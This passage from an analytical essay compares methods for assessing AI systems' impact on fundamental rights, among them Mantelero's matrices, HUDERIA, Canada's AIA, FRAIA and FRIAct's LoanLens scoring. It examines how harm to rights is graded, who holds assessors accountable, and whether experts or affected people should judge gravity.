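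But questions under other headings also involve rights, including some about data protection and disability, so rights account for more of the total than those 20 points. This supports Mantelero's complaint that the tool scatters questions about rights. He also found odd differences in the points. A system receives 3 points if its clients are particularly vulnerable, but 4 if it creates or worsens barriers for people with disabilities, who are one of the vulnerable groups.

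A second score covers consultation and other safeguards. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its impact score falls by 15%. Otherwise, the score stays the same. Mantelero found no evidence for either figure. The rule is also strange because a department that just misses the threshold gets no credit. For a system with the maximum score, the reduction would be almost 19 points, nearly as many as all five rights questions can add. The reduction applies to the whole score, even if the safeguards don't address the most serious harm.

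A government can use a single total score to decide which systems need closer supervision, but the score cannot show which right is in danger. Mantelero still recommends the Canadian tool's list of safeguards, and he cites its questions about non-automated alternatives when he argues that assessors should ask whether a task needs AI.

### A rare disease in four tools

Mantelero's best-known example against the HUDERIA's use of headcounts is an AI system in a national health service that discriminates against people with a rare disease. Only 5,000 people have the disease, so the HUDERIA's 2021 draft would put them in its lowest band for the number of people affected, even though the system may harm every one of them.

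He applies the example only to that step. To compare the tools, suppose that the discrimination is very likely and that it leaves the patients in lasting worse health. The results would be:

| Tool | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mantelero's method | Very high exposure, because the system may harm the whole group | Mantelero |
| Mantelero's method | High or very high risk | Own calculation |
| HUDERIA, 2021, counting only the patients | 3 + 0.5 + 4 = 7.5, high risk | Own calculation |
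| HUDERIA, 2021, counting everyone the system affects | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, very high risk | Own calculation |
| HUDERIA, 2026 | No set result, but high exposure | Own application |
| FRAIA, first edition | Serious interference, which needs a justification | Own application |
| Canada's AIA, 2024 | Up to 12 of 126 points from the questions on rights, equality and health | Own calculation |

The calculation for Mantelero's method uses the matrices from the talking doll case, where very high likelihood and medium severity already gave a high risk. The HUDERIA calculation uses a gravity of 3, the level the Turing team assigned to discrimination in its sample report. The Canadian figure assumes each of the five questions carries 4 points. The full Canadian score would also depend on the project and its data, which the example does not describe.

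The example is weaker than it looks, because the total still comes out as high even when assessors count only the patients. The Turing team also tells assessors to estimate how many people the whole system would affect at full scale. For a national health service, that could easily exceed a million, which would make the risk very high. The draft's real defect is that it uses this one number for every harm, so it cannot distinguish a bias against 5,000 patients from a fault that affects everybody.

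Mantelero's percentages avoid this defect only if the assessors identify the right group. If they took all patients as the group at risk, 5,000 people would be very few, and exposure would be low. Percentages also leave out the size of the group, so harm to all of 50 people and harm to all of 5 million get the same exposure. The 2026 HUDERIA handles this better, because assessors consider both the number of people and the share of the group. It also suggests taking account of both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many.

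### Who checks the assessors?

The wider literature on algorithmic impact assessment focuses less on formulas than on who sees the results and can act on them. Stahl and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, analysed 38 assessments and concluded that they work best for stimulating reflection and discussion. This conclusion supports the awareness-raising tools that Mantelero considers incomplete, although reflection inside an organisation does not make it answerable to anyone else.

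*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor that has to explain its conduct and a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company that assesses its own system and files the report answers to no forum. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) adds that firms have reasons, including profit and fear of liability, to weaken such assessments from within. He still supports them, because even imperfect documents can help regulators learn how firms make decisions.

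The objection applies to HRESIA in its original, voluntary form, because the organisation answers the questionnaire, chooses the experts and decides whether to follow their advice. An expert committee can improve the analysis, but even with a few lay members it is not a forum in Moss and colleagues' sense unless it can impose consequences.

The other assessments have the same problem to different degrees. The Turing team recommended an oversight board with representatives of affected people, but only for systems with lasting effects on more than 100,000 people. The current HUDERIA leaves most such choices to authorities and project teams. The Dutch government encourages public bodies to publish their assessments in a register, which at least lets outsiders read them.

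Under the AI Act, an organisation that used Mantelero's method would have to report its results to a market surveillance authority, which could serve as a forum for holding it to account. Mantelero expects this duty to make deployers take the assessment more seriously than the DPIA, which data protection authorities usually see only if they ask for it or a dispute arises. But the market surveillance authority need not review every report, and the public has no general right to read them. Member states set the penalties for breaching Article 27 and may exempt public bodies from fines. As a fallback, Mantelero points to the GDPR, which already lets data protection authorities demand a DPIA that covers other rights and fine organisations that fail to produce one. He admits that they have made little use of this power.

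## Can harm to a right be graded, and who should grade it?

An authority can use an assessment only if its grades mean something. Some legal scholars doubt that harm to a right can be graded at all. Others accept grading but find Mantelero's descriptions too vague, want numbers instead of labels, or object to leaving the grading to experts. Mantelero has good answers to the doubts about grading and the demand for numbers, but the complaints about vagueness and experts are largely justified.

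### Rights as boundaries

Lawyers usually ask whether someone has violated a right, while risk managers ask how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Malgieri and Santos's *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (2025) describes how EU data protection law combined these approaches and started a dispute. Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit warned in 2015 that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. Yeung and Bygrave later treated rights as moral boundaries that protect human dignity. These five scholars were writing about data protection in general, not about Mantelero's method.

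If a company plans a system that would discriminate, a lawyer who treats the right as a boundary tells it to stop, while a risk manager may try to lower the risk from high to medium. Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025) raise this worry about the AI Act in *Governing AI Through Assessment*. They argue that the FRIA seems to presuppose that an effect on rights becomes permissible once someone manages it, and ask who decides which risks are manageable.

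Yeung and Bygrave proposed forbidding any data processing that would clearly violate a right, and assessing likelihood and severity only in borderline cases. Mantelero calls this more restrictive than his own view. The two views are closer than that suggests, because he also wants assessors to begin by asking whether the law allows a given use of AI.

Mantelero also does not think that benefits alone can justify a high risk to a right. Masai and colleagues list the acceptability of risk as a feature of the FRIA, and quote his statement that a risk may remain high if the potential benefits justify it. But he was describing the AI Act's general approach to high-risk systems, which resembles chemical industry regulation. He goes on to say that a high risk to fundamental rights is not acceptable unless the Act makes a specific exception or a competing interest prevails in a balancing test.

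Lower risks can still remain, as in the Catalan student platform, where three of the four rights ended with a medium risk. Mantelero assumes, as is usual in risk theory, that no risk is ever zero. This is less damaging to his method than it looks, because a possible violation has not yet happened, and assessors can only forecast before anyone uses a system. But somebody must still decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, and Masai and colleagues rightly want that decision made openly.

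The best argument for grading harm to a right comes from Malgieri and Santos, who prefer the rights-based approach but distinguish a violation from an interference. An interference can be trivial, or so severe that a court declares it a violation. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is worse, filming them through their living room window is worse still, and filming them in the toilet is among the most intense interferences. The EU's Court of Justice already grades interferences. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on communications data, it required "measuring the seriousness of the interference" before deciding whether a public interest could justify it.

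Grading harm to a right does not by itself make the right negotiable, since courts grade interferences in order to protect rights. Mantelero's ordinal scale also only ranks harms, and he keeps the results for each right separate to prevent trade-offs between them. The argument for grading is weaker for the prohibition of torture, which allows no exceptions, so even a mild grade could not help to justify the act.

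Lost money and damaged health are easier to measure than lost privacy or free speech, so Malgieri and Santos fear that assessors who look only for harm will neglect violations that leave no such damage. Mantelero partly agrees and thinks Article 27 should have referred to "adverse impacts" instead of "harm", to cover every limitation of a right.

### What makes a harm serious?

Malgieri and Santos criticise Mantelero by name for vagueness, although they also thank him for feedback. They quote his reliance on "the result of expert evaluation" and accept that experts are necessary, but they find no solid and detailed guidance on how those experts should grade a risk. They consider "gravity" just a synonym for severity. Mantelero divides it into intensity, consequences and duration, which they consider important but insufficiently developed. They have the same complaint about the "seriousness"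 of an interference in the Dutch FRAIA.

The criticism of the gravity scale is fair, because Mantelero and Esposito's levels hardly help an assessor decide whether a harm is "significant" or "serious". The levels for effort are better because they mention things an assessor can look for, such as extra costs or worse health. Court decisions could provide the missing guidance on gravity, but the assessors of the Catalan student platform cited none.

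Malgieri and Santos propose three groups of parameters:

| Group | What assessors consider |
|---|---|
| The breach of the law | How seriously the law treats it, whether it is reversible, how long it lasts, how far it spreads, and whether it breaks several rules |
| Perceptions of the breach | The views of society, the affected groups and the affected individuals |
| Effects on people's lives | Money, time, the number of people, reversibility, and well-being, including health and lost opportunities |

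One of their examples is a recruitment system that has learned from biased data and rejects qualified applicants because of their surname, race or gender. They use it only to discuss reversibility, but other parameters fit it too:

- **The law:** EU law prohibits discrimination in employment. Malgieri and Santos also give a breach more weight when one side has much more power, as an employer usually has over an applicant.
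- **Duration:** The bias recurs with every vacancy until someone corrects the system.
- **Perception:** Groups with a long history of exclusion from good jobs may consider the rejections graver than the employer does. An assessor could ask them, or a trade union.
- **Lost opportunity:** A rejected applicant loses wages and perhaps a step in a career.
- **Reversibility:** The company can correct the system, and Malgieri and Santos think that an applicant might fully recover from the loss of the job. But they also suggest that a discriminatory hiring decision may be an irreversible breach of the law, whatever happens to the applicant afterwards.

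This is much more useful than the word "serious", because assessors can see what evidence to collect and exactly where they disagree. But it doesn't produce a final grade. Malgieri and Santos rate each parameter as low, medium or high, then leave the overall judgement to a human who considers all the circumstances. They concede that passing a hard question to experts may only move the difficulty elsewhere, and their own last step has this problem.

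Some parameters also overlap. Reversibility, duration and the number of people appear under both the breach and its effects, so an assessor could easily count them twice. Counting the rules broken can also mislead. In another of their examples, a company breaches four provisions of the GDPR by a single omission, not telling people they can withdraw their consent. Assessors can also only guess at the perceptions of people a system has not yet affected.

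Malgieri and Santos leave out likelihood because they think others have already explained it more precisely. Their list therefore cannot replace Mantelero's method, but it could help assessors rate gravity and effort.

### A number for every right

Other researchers want numerical scores. In *Fundamental rights and artificial intelligence impact assessment* (2025), Bertaina, Biganzoli and colleagues proposed what they called a new quantitative methodology. Four of them then worked on its successor, FRIAct. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Bocconi University and the Católica Global School of Law, extended FRIAct to generative AI in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*. They cite Mantelero but do not argue against him. They complain that the field has no generally adopted method, and they want one that gives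 reproducible scores.

FRIAct starts with a questionnaire about the system. Most of the technical answers receive a risk level from 1 to 10, and the average becomes the questionnaire score. A few answers stop the assessment at once, for example that nobody can override the system's decisions. Assessors then rate each affected right from 1 to 10 for the intensity of the harm, the effort of remedying it and its likelihood. The calculation for a system not yet in use is:

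- severity = (intensity + effort) ÷ 2
- impact = severity × likelihood
- final score = 0.3 × questionnaire score + 0.7 × impact

The questionnaire score is first multiplied by ten, so both parts of the final score are out of 100. A system passes if its final score is below 50. It needs mitigation or monitoring at 50 or above, and the organisation cannot develop it as planned at 75 or above.

Cosentini and colleagues demonstrate the method on LoanLens, a fictional system for a bank. A machine-learning model gives each loan applicant a credit score, and a chatbot helps an employee examine the score and the applicant's documents. The employee decides on the loan and can override the score.

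For human dignity, they rated the intensity as 10, because wrongly refusing a loan could badly damage a person's sense of worth and control. They rated effort as 2 and likelihood as 1, which gave a severity of 6 and an impact of 6. With a questionnaire score of 31, the final score was 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5. The nine rights they assessed all scored between 12.1 and 13.5, so LoanLens passed easily.

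Mantelero had already argued that such figures are more precise than the evidence justifies, and LoanLens supports his argument. The rights of the elderly receive a score of 12.45, but the ratings behind it are guesses. Every right is rated 2 for effort and 1 for likelihood because Cosentini and colleagues expect the employee to catch mistakes, but LoanLens is an invented case and provides no evidence of how often employees do. Human oversight also lowers the questionnaire score, so the same safeguard improves the result three times.

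The thresholds are a bigger problem. Suppose the likelihood of harm to dignity were 9, or almost certain on FRIAct's scale, and nothing else changed. The impact would rise to 54 and the final score to 47.1, which still passes. An almost certain harm of the greatest possible intensity would then need no mitigation. Cosentini and colleagues admit that the weights and thresholds are arbitrary and offer them as a starting point, but a bank could still use them to approve a harmful system.

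For a system already in use, they average likelihood with a rating based on accuracy. LoanLens's credit model must be at least 80% accurate, which gives a rating of 2. That rating and a higher questionnaire score raise the final score for dignity to 18.6. Accuracy can be measured, but it is the wrong thing to measure here, because a model could be right about 80% of all applicants and a much smaller share of young people with little credit history. Mantelero accepts performance figures as useful background for an assessment, but not as measures of the effect on rights.

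His own example of something that nobody can measure exactly was discrimination by a credit scoring system. LoanLens would have been an ideal test, but its table of scores omits non-discrimination, along with private life and data protection. Leaving out non-discrimination is strange because Cosentini and colleagues identify foreigners, women and people with disabilities as possible victims of bias.

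FRIAct has some advantages. It scores each right separately, as Mantelero's method does, although the shared questionnaire supplies more than two thirds of the 13.5 points for dignity. Its formulas are also easy to check, so a reader can see that the thresholds are too lenient. Mantelero's matrices also involve choices about how much each variable counts, but a table of colours makes those choices harder to notice. Still, an organisation can publish its reasoning without turning it into decimal scores.

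### Experts and the people affected

Masai and colleagues approach the FRIA from technology assessment, the study of what new technologies may do to society. The US Congress created an office for this work in 1972. Early practitioners mostly tried to predict consequences, but later ones increasingly involved citizens, because predictions were uncertain and experts missed what other people knew or valued. Masai and colleagues criticise the FRIA as a whole, drawing on Mantelero's article, the Catalan model and FRIAct. They did not study its use in practice, and they present many of their criticisms as open questions.

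Their main objection is that experts who grade the risks also decide whose knowledge counts, which turns a political choice into a technical one. The people affected might grade a harm differently or not want the system at all. This matters most when a technology changes habits and relationships, because people disagree about whether such changes are bad. For example, one older person may welcome a voice assistant as company, while another feels watched.

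Some of their other criticisms apply more to the AI Act than to Mantelero. They write that the FRIA covers the technology itself instead of its place in society, and that deployers assess a system too late to change its design. Mantelero makes a similar complaint about the Act's conformity assessment, which he thinks pays too little attention to context. He notes that the same decision support system may carry greater risks in a humanitarian emergency, when stress can worsen the data, the bias and the way people use the system. He also has assessors ask early on whether a task needs AI, which lets them challenge the project itself.

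Mantelero also agrees with much of the criticism about participation. He regrets that the AI Act made participation optional and considers this neglect contrary to best practice. He thinks even the European Parliament's stronger proposal was closer to consultation than to participation. Mantelero (2025) called for a model that combines expert evaluation with the participation of stakeholders and rightsholders.

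But he gives them only a supporting role, and they had no role in the Catalan trial. Masai and colleagues' criticism is therefore fair as a description of how organisations have used the method, though not of everything Mantelero wants from it.

Letting the affected people do all the grading would create other problems, because they can make mistakes that only an expert would discover. Malgieri and Santos cite guidance in which the Danish Institute for Human Rights warns that people may not know about a harm. A user may feel safe because a platform promises to anonymise personal data, even though a flaw lets outsiders work out who the user is. People also sometimes perceive a harm that hasn't occurred, as when someone believes that a platform is suppressing a post that is merely unpopular.

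An expert cannot learn from case law how a student feels about a red mark on a dashboard. The people affected should therefore help decide how grave a harm is, while experts check the facts and the law. Mantelero already advises experts to record how far they agree, an idea he takes from Australian guidelines on emergency risks. Assessors could also record where experts and affected people disagree, instead of resolving those disagreements before outsiders see them.

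### Would two teams give the same grade?

Subjective judgement would matter less if separate teams usually reached the same grades. The Catalan cases do not test this, because the participants discussed each case together and produced one set of grades, and LoanLens also has only one set of scores. FRIAct's formulas guarantee the same result only if assessors enter the same ratings. If a second team rated the likelihood of harm to dignity as 5 instead of 1, the final score before use would rise from 13.5 to 30.3.

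In a fair test, several teams would grade a system from the same description without talking to each other. Researchers would need to compare the teams' grades for all four of Mantelero's variables as well as the final risk levels, because teams can disagree on the variables and still reach the same risk level, just as his matrices hid improvements to the student platform. Some teams should include people the system would affect, to show whether leaving them out changes the grades.
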